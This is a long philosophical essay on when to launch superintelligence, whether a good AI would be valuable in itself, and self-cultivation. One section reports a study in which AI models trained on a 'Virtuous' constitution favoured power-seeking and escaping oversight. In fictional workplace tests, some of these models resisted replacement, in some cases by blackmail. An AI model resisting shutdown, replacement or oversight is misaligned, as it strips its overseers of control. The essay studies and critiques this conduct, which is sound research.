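Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The weights q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. A constant yearly risk of m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so the condition compares the quality-weighted years people have now, q₀/m₀, with those they can expect from a launch, (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises from 97.1 to 98.6 percent in the 1,400-year case and from one third to two thirds in the 60-year case.

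The threshold also depends heavily on there being no other cure for ageing. If ordinary medicine brought m₀ down to m₁, and life were equally good either way, the threshold would be zero and no risk would be worth taking. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing, or even a confident expectation of one, could justify postponing the launch for decades, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is. The model also assumes that death is the worst outcome. An AI that kept people alive in misery would make q₁ negative, and even a modest chance of that could cancel much of the expected gain.

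### How long to wait

Nobody really has to choose between now and never, since safety research can make a later launch less dangerous. Bostrom therefore supposes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting a year means that about one in forty of the people alive will die before they can benefit, but it improves the odds for the rest. The best moment to launch is when these effects balance, which happens when the risk has fallen to

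p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines. If it declines by 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105 and p is about 19 percent. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, it takes 9.4 years to get there. The model therefore recommends waiting almost a decade and then launching a machine that has a 19 percent chance of killing everyone.

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an earlier launch. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, most of it is gone in under two years. If it falls by 1 percent a year, waiting reduces it so little that a person with 40 years left does better if the launch happens immediately, despite the 50 percent risk.

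Discounting has a larger effect than Bostrom's summary suggests. Many people care less about a year of life the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years are worth about 18. The threshold in the simple choice between now and never then falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent, or to about 72 percent if later life is also twice as good.

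The table gives the best delay when the risk starts at 50 percent, using figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column also assumes that people are averse to gambling with their lives, to the degree health economists have typically measured.

| Yearly fall in risk | All years count equally | 3% discount | 3% discount, later life twice as good | The same, with risk aversion |
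|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

When safety research goes quickly, the assumptions about value hardly matter. When it goes slowly, they can change the answer from "now" to "never". (At least one of the published figures is also wrong. For a risk that starts at 95 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, with no discounting, the paper prints a delay of 14.3 years, but its own formula gives about 31.)

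A more elaborate version separates the years before anyone can build the system from a deliberate pause afterwards. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it in their work. In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, at 25 percent for another year, and slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years. If people can also speed up the first stage, the best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to skip that stage entirely and still pause for 1.3 years. The launch then comes 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have been built.

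The best launch date also depends on age. The model treats each person's yearly risk of death as constant. If the danger starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, an 80-year-old with eight years left does best if the launch happens now, while a ten-year-old with 65 years left does best to wait about 13 years, until the danger is down to 12 percent. Bostrom argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should set an earlier date, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

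He acknowledges that the calculations ignore future generations and more exotic matters such as the moral status of digital minds. He also acknowledges that they assume somebody can choose the launch date, when a clumsy pause might drive the work into military or secret programmes. He rightly concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, although "swift to harbor, slow to berth" sounds a lot like one.

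### Counting the people who might live later

Bostrom (2003) had earlier argued, in *Astronomical Waste*, for putting safety far ahead of speed. He asked how much value humanity loses by delaying the settlement of the stars. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars, and supposed that 10¹⁰ people could live around each, or 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, every second of delay means that more than ten trillion fewer lives are lived. If computers could also run human minds, the figure would rise to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

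Bostrom concluded from such numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, though they might seem to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades wastes only a tiny fraction of their resources, while extinction wastes all of them. Suppose the resources will last for T years and yield the same amount of good each year. A delay of D years then loses a fraction D/T of the total, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains one hundredth of it. The cut is worth the delay as long as D is less than T/100. If T is a billion years, the cut is worth any delay shorter than 10 million years.

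The 2026 model implies that a much shorter delay is justified, because people alive today die at a rate of about one in forty a year while they wait. When the risk is already low, cutting it by one percentage point is worth a delay of only about five months, compared with 10 million years on the other view. This difference is the main reason the two views recommend different projects.

Someone who holds the impersonal view would not, in practice, wait millions of years, because other dangers accumulate in the meantime. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that something else destroys humanity, that a successful superintelligence would remove this danger, and that the risk from AI again starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Someone who wants only to maximise humanity's chance of survival should launch when the AI risk reaches about 0.9 percent, after roughly 38 years.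 The person-affecting model gave a launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19 percent. At the current death rate, more than two billion people would die during the 38-year wait, but on the impersonal view humanity's better chance of survival justifies waiting.

Bostrom had already described this conflict in 2003, and the 2026 paper adds numbers to it. He wrote that a utilitarian who counts everyone should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed, but that one with a person-affecting view must balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk that living people die of old age first. He added that if no one now alive will live long enough to benefit from the new technology, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person, which makes it comparable to world poverty or disease rather than an overriding concern.

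The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give the best-known general statement of the impersonal case in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. This is a claim about value, and they argue separately for a matching claim about duty. *It's Good to Create Happy People* reports their calculation that each dollar spent on reducing existential risk adds about 10 billion people to the expected future population. They assumed that the future would contain 10²⁴ people in expectation and that $1 billion of careful spending on AI safety would cut existential risk by at least 0.001 percentage points, or one part in 100,000. Multiplying the population by the risk reduction gives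 10¹⁹ people for $1 billion, or 10 billion people per dollar.

For someone who accepts this, work that only brings a good AI forward by a year has almost no value. The impersonal view therefore supports work on an AI's intentions, and delay where it helps, but gives almost no support to speed. The view also assumes that a hostile AI would destroy the value of the future as an asteroid would. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* disputes this comparison because an AI that wiped out humanity might then build a civilisation, whereas an asteroid would leave none behind.

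### What people want for themselves

Bostrom's 2026 paper shocked Häggström, who counts him among his biggest influences on AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the model measures how long and how well people live but largely ignores what else they want. He and many others now alive care about future generations, but the calculation gives that concern no weight. He also doubts that people want the gamble for themselves. If the average person were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects they would answer with an obscenity rather than 95 percent, or even 1 percent.

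That is a guess, since he cites no survey, but people's attitudes to smaller gambles suggest that he is partly right. In the version of the model with risk aversion, the value of a person's remaining life is proportional to the number of years raised to the power 1 − γ, where a higher γ means more caution. Bostrom takes 0.26 as a typical value from health economics. With that value and no discounting, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, and the threshold falls only from 97 to 93 percent. But someone who would refuse a 10 percent risk of death even to double her remaining years must have a γ of at least 0.85, which means she should accept no more than about a 42 percent risk for the 1,400 years. As γ approaches 1, the acceptable risk falls to zero. The thresholds therefore depend heavily on how cautious people are, and a moderately cautious person's threshold is far below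 the headline figure.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that people want their children to be happy, and want the world not to end and to keep making sense to them. Bostrom replied that he wasn't endorsing the person-affecting view, only working out one component of a more complicated ethics. He thought that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. This seems fair for relatives who are already alive, but such an adjustment can't account for a woman's hope for great-grandchildren who haven't been born.

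Evidence about how much people care for unborn generations is mixed. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on current citizens than on preventing climate change, and often leave their successors large debts. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, whose subjects did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way, though most of those told to assume a very good future did. A critic of the paper suggested asking politicians about a world in which everybody becomes infertile but lives out a happy life. He was confident that practically all of them would call this a catastrophe, and he is surely right. Most people seem to care about the survival of humanity for its own sake, though much less than a strict impersonal view would require.

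The same critic argued that Bostrom's reasoning implies every earlier generation should have staked everything on some faint hope of immortality. This is an overstatement, because under the simple model the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of success is above about 3 percent, and no alchemist could offer odds that good. But if someone in 1800 could have offered a 5 percent chance, the model would have favored taking it, and in all likelihood none of us would have been born. That result is hard to welcome, although a consistent defender of the person-affecting view can answer that nobody would have been there to regret it.

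Häggström thinks it would be paternalistic to override people's stated preferences on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. The model's result is about life expectancy, and most people might still refuse something that raises it.

### Whether the future is long enough

The impersonal case depends on humanity having a very long future if it survives the next few decades. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), argues that people who think the risk of extinction is high are poorly placed to assume this. His simplest model gives humanity the same chance r of extinction in every century, and gives every century it survives the same value v. The expected value of the future is then

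v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20 percent, that comes to only four centuries' worth.

A project that removes a fraction f of this century's risk, and leaves later centuries' risk unchanged, raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Surviving is worth this century plus everything expected afterwards, or v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The project is therefore worth f × r × v/r, or f × v, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life, and one that removed a tenth of it would be worth ten years. Ten years of life for eight billion people is an enormous good, but it is far less than 10²³ lives.

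Many writers answer that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall. If it fell to one in 10,000 per century, surviving this century would be worth about 10,000 centuries. A project that cut this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent would then gain 200 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model. Advanced AI is one of the better reasons to expect such a fall, since a well-intentioned superintelligence might prevent wars and counter engineered diseases. Bostrom lists both among its possible benefits. But the impersonal case then relies on a claim about what superintelligence would do for safety over thousands of centuries, for which nobody has much evidence.

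Risk must also fall further than people tend to notice. A billion years is 10 million centuries, so for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average risk per century must be below about two in a million. Thorstad complains that arguments for the huge value of small reductions in risk often treat a cut in the risk over the whole billion years as though it were a cut in the risk this century, which is far easier to achieve. The 10-million-year exchange rate in *Astronomical Waste* is correct if a percentage point means one more chance in a hundred of lasting the whole billion years. A safety project that gets humanity through the next fifty years achieves that only if the centuries that follow are almost perfectly safe.

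### Small chances and unknown effects

The future might be very long, but any one project may contribute very little to reaching it. Suppose one option is certain to save 200,000 people and another has a one in a trillion chance of making 10²⁴ lives possible. The second has an expected value of 10¹² lives, five million times as much, so maximising expected value means choosing it, even if the odds were many thousands of times worse. Häggström recalls Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. In a 2016 book, Häggström said he was "extremely uneasy" that politicians might come to take this literally as a guide to policy.

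His worry has some force, because almost any project can claim a one in a trillion chance of saving the future, and nobody can check the claim. But ignoring small chances altogether isn't sensible either. A single vote or seat belt rarely makes a difference, and both can be worth the trouble. The risk from AI is also not as tiny as the chance in the example. If the total risk is several percent, a large research programme may change it by enough to matter under any ordinary way of making decisions. The difficulty is greatest for a small donor who has been told that her $100 will add a trillion people to the expected future. She would be wise to examine the assumptions behind that figure before considering the figure itself.

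Another difficulty is that people often can't tell whether a project will make the future better or worse. Good had this doubt about building his ultraintelligent machine, and it applies equally to efforts to make AI safe. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which campaigning for a pause might backfire. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while nobody trains new systems, so development would restart with a dangerous leap. If the campaign fails and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who warned of one. A temporary ban might also become permanent and deprive humanity of AI's benefits. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, and he grants that a failed campaign might also do some good by increasing funding for safety research.

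Defenders of the impersonal view can reply that extinction is the one outcome whose long-term effects are easy to predict. Nobody can say what a school built in 2026 will have done for the world by 3000, but if everyone is dead by 2040, there will be no people in 3000. This is a good reply, and it supports the goal of avoiding extinction, but it is less helpful in choosing how to pursue that goal. If a project has a 60 percent chance of cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected effect is a cut of only 0.002 points. A slightly more pessimistic estimate, with the chance of success below 50 percent, would turn that expected cut into an increase.

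### A billion dollars of malaria nets

The charity evaluator GiveWell has usually estimated that saving a life through its best programmes, which include malaria nets, costs about $5,000. At that price, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. If only people alive today count, an AI project given the same money has to cut the chance of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points (200,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000) to save as many people in expectation.

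The ages of those who would die matter a little. Malaria mostly kills small children, who lose perhaps 60 years each, while the average person would lose 40 to extinction. Counting years instead of lives raises the required cut to about 0.004 points. The prospect of living for 1,400 years changes the comparison less than one might think, because a child saved by a net this year would probably still be alive to benefit from it.

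If a successful launch stopped nearly all deaths at once, as in the simple models, bringing it forward by a day would save about 170,000 people. To match the nets, $1 billion spent on speed would have to bring the launch forward by about 28 hours without making it more dangerous. That condition is demanding, because the gain would disappear if losing 28 hours of safety work raised the risk by 0.0025 percentage points.

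On Greaves and MacAskill's figure, $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points, which saves 80,000 living people in expectation, fewer than half as many as the same money spent on nets. The nets are therefore the better choice on the person-affecting count. If 10²⁴ future people are included, the same cut is worth 10¹⁹ lives, far more than the nets save. Greaves and MacAskill offered 0.001 as a deliberately cautious minimum, so a person-affecting donor might still prefer the AI project if she thought the true figure was three times as high.

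It is very doubtful that anyone can estimate a change in extinction risk as small as the break-even figure of one part in 40,000. Researchers have tested bed nets in large randomised trials, and their estimates of the cost per life saved may still be wrong by a factor of two or three. Nobody can run a trial on extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence built by present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, while other informed people put the danger below 1 percent. If the total risk from AI is 10 percent, the project has to remove one 4,000th of it to break even, which is an easier target to judge. That sounds easy for a first billion dollars, spent on problems that hardly anyone was studying. It is much less obvious for a further billion spent in 2026, when the leading companies already employ safety researchers and the money may attract people who would have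 done similar work anyway.

A donor who counts only living people should therefore treat the AI project and the nets as roughly comparable, with the AI project perhaps ten times better or ten times worse. A donor who also counts future people can overestimate the size of the effect by far more and still favor the AI project, because even a cut in the risk of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10¹³ lives on Greaves and MacAskill's figures. But her conclusion depends on the future being as long as they suppose, and on her money lowering the risk rather than raising it.

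## Whether a good artificial mind would be valuable in itself

In the comparison with malaria nets, a good AI is valuable because of the lives it saves or makes possible. Some writers think it would also be worth creating for its own sake, much as a kind person's life seems to have value beyond the good she does for others. If they are right, people have a reason to build a good AI even without forecasts of disease, launch dates or the length of the future.

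Suppose engineers build a kind and wise AI in a sealed box. It would help anyone it could reach, but no signal ever leaves the box, and the engineers learn nothing from making it. The AI is useless, so any value it has must come from its existence.

### A good will that achieves nothing

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* that nothing in the world, "or even out of it", is good without qualification except a good will. Intelligence and courage are usually good to have, but they make a bad person more dangerous. Kant did not restrict the claim to human beings, so it can apply to a machine if a machine can have a will. He also considered a case much like the box, in which bad luck prevents a good will from achieving anything despite its best efforts. Even then, he wrote in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, "like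 a jewel, it would shine by itself".

In the fuller extract in Lumen Learning's *First Section*, Kant places a good will far above anything it could do to satisfy people's inclinations, even all of them together. This makes good sense as a warning against giving up one's own good will for comfort. Although it sounds like lexical priority, where no amount of other goods could outweigh a good will, it doesn't imply that anyone should let people go hungry while manufacturing good wills. As the commentary in Perlego's *Moral Law Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* points out, Kant did not think a good will was the only good thing.

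The worth of a good will does not imply a duty to create more good wills. Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, thinks that Kantian reasoning probably gives us no duty to bring AIs into existence, because it concerns how we treat beings who exist or are going to exist. This seems right. A couple with one kind daughter may think nothing could replace her goodness, but they have no duty to have another child.

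### Making our betters

Other writers do argue that people should create beings better than themselves. Dietrich (2011), in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, starts from the claim that people are required to get better at morality, unlike mathematics or music. He thinks evolution limits how far they can improve, because it gave them strong preferences for kin, for their own group and for mating. He blames these preferences for child abuse, racism and rape. In his view, machines without that history could fully accept that others matter as much as oneself, a step he calls the "Copernican turn". He concludes that we have a duty to build such machines and should then bring about our own extinction.

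The conclusion doesn't follow, even if Dietrich is right about evolution. A duty to behave better concerns one's own conduct, and a violent man does not fulfil it by raising a gentle son. Dietrich also mentions that every country has now outlawed slavery, which suggests that people can still improve morally. If the machines were as good as he expects, they could presumably live alongside us and help us behave better.

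Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues from well-being instead. He assumes that we will be able to build minds with whatever morally relevant features we like, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out ageing, cruelty and hopeless desires. He also holds that if we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, we should, even if this changes who will exist. Land and energy are limited, and artificial creatures might use them to live better lives than humans can. He concludes that humanity should let itself die out and leave these resources to them.

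Shiller rules out replacing humanity by force or suicide. He imagines each human generation being smaller than the last, with artificial descendants for company, and he would allow a few small human communities to remain. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty or only the "good and decent thing" to do. But his principle applies only when we would lose little, and most people would think the end of humanity a very great loss. He compares attachment to humanity's survival to bias in favour of one's own race or sex. The comparison is unfair to a woman who hopes for grandchildren, since she can want them without thinking that anyone else matters less.

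Shiller's argument also gives little support to *well-intentioned* AI in particular. A contented machine that cared about nobody would count for just as much, as long as it did no harm. The "Cosmist" view described in *The Artilect War* (de Garis 2008) gives little support to it either. Cosmists want to build godlike machines and see humanity as a stepping stone to a higher form of being. De Garis estimates that a machine the size of an asteroid could process 10³⁶ times as many bits per second as a human brain. That would make it higher in one sense, but it might not be well-intentioned. When de Garis asked his audiences whether humanity should build such machines even at the risk of extermination, between 40 and 60 percent usually said yes. People who attend such talks are not typical of the public, though, and de Garis described himself as highly ambivalent.

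The young Yudkowsky was more guarded than the Cosmists. He called extermination by a superintelligence a "Shiva-Singularity". He ranked it well below a future in which everyone survives and keeps growing, and preferred it only to deaths that were more pointless. Leaving something better behind may comfort people who are going to die anyway, but it gives them no reason to prefer extinction to survival. He also suggested that if superintelligences had no use for us, they might be right, and that we would agree if we understood the issues. That suggestion relies on the link between intelligence and goodness that he later gave up.

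### Whether programmed kindness is a good will

A machine designed to be kind may be no more admirable than a well-made clock. In *On the Construction of Artificial Moral Agents Agents*, Fasulo (2020) says that a moral agent must be conscious and able to choose. He calls a machine with built-in good conduct a moral "exemplar", and thinks it deserves no more moral credit than Hitler's dog did for loving its master.

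Kant's own account is less strict about choice. In Lumen Learning's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, he defines a will as the capacity to act on one's conception of laws, and allows for a being whose reason always leads it to do what is right. Being unable to do wrong therefore doesn't disqualify the AI in the box. People don't choose their temperaments either, and we wouldn't call a woman a puppet because her upbringing left her unable to torture a cat. It seems to matter instead whether the machine understands why cruelty is wrong and acts for that reason, which is hard to establish from its behaviour.

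Consciousness is a more serious difficulty. Dietrich agrees that morality requires it, because sympathy is a feeling, but he thinks it comes "for free" with human-level intelligence because we are intelligent machines and we are conscious. That shows that a conscious machine is possible, but not that every intelligent machine will be conscious. Similarly, birds fly and have feathers, but aeroplanes fly without them. If the AI sealed in the box has no experiences, it is difficult to see why its existence should matter to anybody.

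### Happy machines and miserable ones

Suppose the machine would be conscious. Most people think a couple who know their child would live in constant agony have a strong reason not to conceive it. Far fewer think a couple who expect a happy child have an equally strong reason to conceive it. Philosophers call this difference the asymmetry.

A person-affecting view is one explanation. A child born into agony has a complaint against its parents, but a happy child who is never conceived does not exist to complain. Similarly, engineers who build a tormented AI wrong it, but engineers who decline to build a happy one wrong no one. Wood (2024), in *Our moral obligation toward future sentient AIs?*, describes people at a conference moving from the claim that keeping a sentient AI as a slave would be wrong to the claim that preventing one from existing would be wrong, although the second does not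 follow from the first.

Shiller doubts that benefits and harms to future people can differ in this way. Most of us think it wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate, even if the policy changes who is born and so leaves no particular person worse off. He argues that we object because the policy chooses a lower level of well-being over a higher one, and that this objection seems to apply equally to passing up an improvement. He adds that nearly every large policy both helps and harms future people, so we could hardly permit any of them if only the harms counted.

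This is a good argument about how well off future generations should be, given that there will be some, but a much weaker one for creating an extra mind. Someone can accept that the next generation should be as happy as possible and still see no reason to enlarge it by adding an AI.

His point about mixed effects does count against a strict version of the asymmetry, though. Every child has some chance of a terrible life, so if only misery counted, nobody should ever have children. A more plausible version lets happiness count but gives suffering extra weight. Let p be the chance that the AI's life is bad, g the goodness of a good life, s the badness of a bad one, and w the extra weight on suffering. Creating the AI is then worthwhile, leaving costs aside, only if

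(1 − p) × g > w × p × s, which means p < g/(g + w × s).

Suppose a good artificial life and a bad one would be equally intense, and suffering counts ten times as much as happiness. Creating the mind then has positive expected value only if the chance of a bad life is below about 9 percent. If the bad life could be a thousand times as intense as the good one, with the same weight on suffering, the chance must be below about 0.01 percent.

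Beckers (2018), in *AAAI*, fears that a conscious AI could suffer intensely. An AI that thinks very fast might experience years of pain in a few seconds, and a bug could affect billions of copies before anybody noticed. He thinks the extra moral weight given to suffering should rise with its intensity. He also argues that no acceptable policy can rule out extreme human suffering, whereas humanity can certainly avoid extreme AI suffering by not trying to build a conscious AI. He concludes that humanity should not try, at least until it has a method that is certain to prevent such suffering. Parents never have that certainty, which makes the standard seem too high, but they do know roughly what makes a child miserable, and no engineer knows this about a machine.

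In *Why we should worry about computer suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a ban on AI research until we can ensure that artificial minds will not have hellish lives. In 2021 he proposed a moratorium until 2050 on work that might produce artificial consciousness. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that his argument rests on a category error, though it accepts his proposal as a general warning against uncontrolled development.

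These worries apply especially to a kind AI. According to *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023), suffering may arise when a system is in a state it is averse to and cannot act on the aversion. An AI that cares about people, knows that some of them are in pain, and is confined so that it cannot help them would be in that position. The engineers could keep it ignorant of the outside world or make it incapable of distress, but the second option would make its sympathy rather shallow.

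### Whether a virtuous machine would take direction

A conscious AI outside the box raises a different problem, because its makers would probably want it to work for them. The cognitive scientist Shimon Edelman argues that deliberately building a human-level conscious AI to serve its creators would amount to bringing back slavery. If he is right, acting for the machine's good may conflict with keeping ourselves safe.

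In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested for this conflict in experiments. They wrote three "constitutions", or lists of principles, had language models criticise and rewrite sample answers to fit each one, and trained further models on the rewritten answers. The "Virtuous" constitution drew on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, and the "Subordinate" one drew on his account of the natural slave. The third was a generic code for a helpful and harmless assistant.

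The researchers asked small models whether they would endorse 779 statements on subjects such as gaining power and escaping human oversight. They also tested larger models in fictional workplaces. In 50 scenarios, someone pressed the AI over several turns to give up some control or resource. In 240 others, the AI learned from staff emails that its organisation planned, for instance, to replace it or to require approval for its actions.

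The Virtuous models endorsed the most statements that would be worrying in a very powerful AI, and the Subordinate models endorsed the fewest. The Virtuous models also resisted more than the Subordinate ones in the workplace tests. When a model already trained on the generic code got further Virtuous training, it endorsed more of the worrying statements, and with further Subordinate training it endorsed fewer. But the Subordinate models were the most willing to help with harmful requests, such as making weapons or harassing someone, because an AI that learns to obey people will also obey bad people.

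One pair of training examples shows how different motives can produce the same behaviour. Under both constitutions, the assistant refused to explain how to steal a wallet. The Virtuous answer appealed to the assistant's own integrity, which sounds like a good will, but the Subordinate answer appealed to its role as an instrument of human authority, which does not.

Del Pinal and colleagues see a systematic tension between an advanced AI's flourishing and human control over it. On their Aristotelian view, a highly intelligent agent flourishes by pursuing its own projects with self-respect, which includes resisting arbitrary interference. Training such an agent to be subordinate would harm it, if it can be harmed at all, but leaving it independent would make a very powerful AI hard to control. They do not say that it would be hostile. It might let people flourish, but their flourishing would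 no longer be entirely up to them.

The experiments are weaker evidence for this tension than the title suggests. Under the Virtuous constitution, the AI should judge every instruction rather than treat it as a command, and helping people is praiseworthy only so far as it exercises the AI's own virtues. A model trained on it could be expected to resist direction. The email test also counted both blackmail and asking for reconsideration as acting against a decision, so a conscientious employee might have done badly. More interestingly, attitudes to power and oversight differed even when the safety training covered only ordinary harmful requests.

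A wise AI might also see good reasons to accept direction. Knowing that people can't yet distinguish it from a clever impostor, it could welcome their checks as an honest treasurer welcomes an audit. Even the Virtuous constitution, which objects to shutdown as humiliation, does not object to "reasoned termination". The conflict is sharper when people's reasons are bad, because an AI that always defers to them is then dangerous, but they can't control one that resists.

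### What to give up for the box

Suppose the box costs $5 million. Spending that on malaria nets instead would save about 1,000 children, at $5,000 a life. If the AI is not conscious, spending the money on the box would be deeply wrong. Even if it is conscious, the person-affecting view gives no reason to create it that could compete with the reason to save the children.

On an impersonal view that counts only happy years, the comparison is closer. The children would gain about 60,000 years of life in total. A contented AI that ran for 60 years at a thousand times human speed would also have 60,000 years of experience, so two such AIs would have more happy years than the children would gain. But there would be just as much reason to build a third and a fourth. Conklin grants that a utilitarian may have some duty to create such minds, but thinks that the damage from mining materials for them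 and powering them, to the AIs as well as to us, outweighs that duty.

This calculation still leaves out kindness. If the AI were replaced with one that was equally happy but vain and indifferent to everyone, the total number of happy years would be the same. Most people would rather the kind one existed, and that preference probably reflects something valuable about a good will. But hardly anyone would let a child die to turn the vain machine into the kind one. The goodness of an artificial mind, apart from its happiness and its effects, seems worth a little extra effort from people who are building one anyway, but it cannot justify giving that work priority over saving lives.

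The answer might be different if humanity were ending. Fasulo thinks we would have a duty to create conscious life only if consciousness would otherwise disappear. He imagines a world in which everyone has decided to stop having children. The last people would have no younger generation to provide for, so if they were confident that the AI would be content, they could reasonably spend most of their remaining resources on it.

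## Cultivating oneself and building a good machine

Someone who values good character can help build a machine that has it, or she can work on her own character. Writers in several traditions put work on oneself first, most of them many centuries before anyone could have proposed building such a machine. They disagreed about why this work matters and what it comes before.

### What four traditions put first

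Chinese Text Project's *Da Xue* contains James Legge's translation of the *Great Learning*, a short text that was central to Confucian education for centuries. It describes how the ancients tried to spread virtue through the kingdom. They first put their own states in order, but to do that they had to regulate their families, and before that, cultivate themselves. To cultivate themselves, they first had to correct their hearts, make their thoughts sincere, and extend their knowledge by investigating things. According to the text, everyone from the emperor down must therefore treat self-cultivation as "the root of everything besides", because what grows from a neglected root will not be in good order.

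The *Great Learning* argues that a peaceful kingdom depends on people cultivating themselves. This doesn't imply that a cultivated person is worth more than a peaceful kingdom, since a peaceful kingdom is the purpose of the whole sequence. Nor can it mean that people should finish improving themselves before they attempt anything else, because the text quotes an inscription from a king's bathtub that calls for renewal every day, so the work never ends. It also remarks that no girl has ever learned to bring up a child in order to marry afterwards. A mother who is really anxious to meet her baby's needs won't be far wrong, and presumably she learns the rest by doing it.

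Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues as they acquire crafts, by practice. They become builders by building, and they become just by doing just things. He thought happiness consists mostly in living virtuously, so the years someone spends becoming brave or fair don't need a later benefit to justify them. Nobody becomes generous without people to give to, or brave without something to fear, so this kind of self-cultivation mostly happens during other projects, which could include building an AI.

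Kant wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that everyone has a duty to pursue her own perfection and the happiness of others. Perfection includes developing one's talents and learning to do one's duty because it is one's duty. He denied that anyone can have a duty to perfect somebody else, since a person's perfection consists in setting her own ends by her own understanding of duty, which nobody can do for her. But he did not rank self-perfection above helping people. Both duties leave some latitude about how much to do and when, so a Kantian who spends ten years building a good AI and neglects some of her own talents hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

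In Mahayana Buddhism, the ideal figure is the bodhisattva, who trains for awakening to free all beings from suffering. Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, wrote a guide to this training, the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*. He argues that if perfect generosity meant ending poverty, the buddhas of the past could not have achieved it, because there are still poor people. He concludes that perfect generosity lies in the willingness to give everything away. He also observes that nobody could find enough leather to cover the earth, but the leather of a pair of sandals does the same job for the wearer.

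Śāntideva's advice to wear sandals rather than cover the earth with leather makes sense for someone who cannot change the ground. But if a superintelligence could end poverty, a bodhisattva would have a strong reason to help build it, since she is training for the sake of others. Śāntideva could answer that poverty isn't the root of suffering, since rich people with resentful minds still suffer. He would probably be right about many of them, but for a mother whose child has malaria, the disease is a more immediate problem than resentment.

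### Acting well and making something good

Suppose an engineer is short-tempered with her children. She spends fifteen years helping to build an AI that never loses patience, and succeeds. The AI may be the best thing she ever does, but she is still short-tempered, and no other person or AI can be patient on her behalf.

Aristotle distinguishes making (*poiesis*) from acting (*praxis*) in a chapter with the English heading *Of knowledge of things variable*, and says that neither includes the other. A craft such as building is a skill of producing things with correct reasoning, and it brings into existence something that might not have existed. The maker aims at a product, such as a house, while for someone who acts well, acting well is itself the aim. An excellent house shows that its builder was skilled, but he may have cheated his labourers, and the quality of the house doesn't make up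 for that.

Self-cultivation is therefore one of the goods that nobody can supply for somebody else, like the father's swimming lessons with his daughter. That doesn't mean it should come first, since nobody else can do the engineer's stretching exercises either, and they don't take priority over famine relief. The same work can also involve both making and acting. If she reports a test result that embarrasses her team, she is both improving the product and behaving honestly. Her work and her character conflict mainly when the project requires her to be dishonest, or when it takes up every evening she could have spent learning to be patient at home.

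A Kantian may say that she owes it to herself to cultivate herself, whatever else she achieves. The usual objection is that a creditor can cancel a debt, so she could release herself from a duty to herself whenever she liked. Kant's answer is roughly that she owes the duty to the rational nature in her and can't waive it. Even if he is right, the duty doesn't require any particular number of hours a week. A surgeon who gives up the violin during an epidemic doesn't wrong herself. An engineer more plausibly does if she lets her colleagues do her moral thinking for ten years because she believes the project is too important for doubts.

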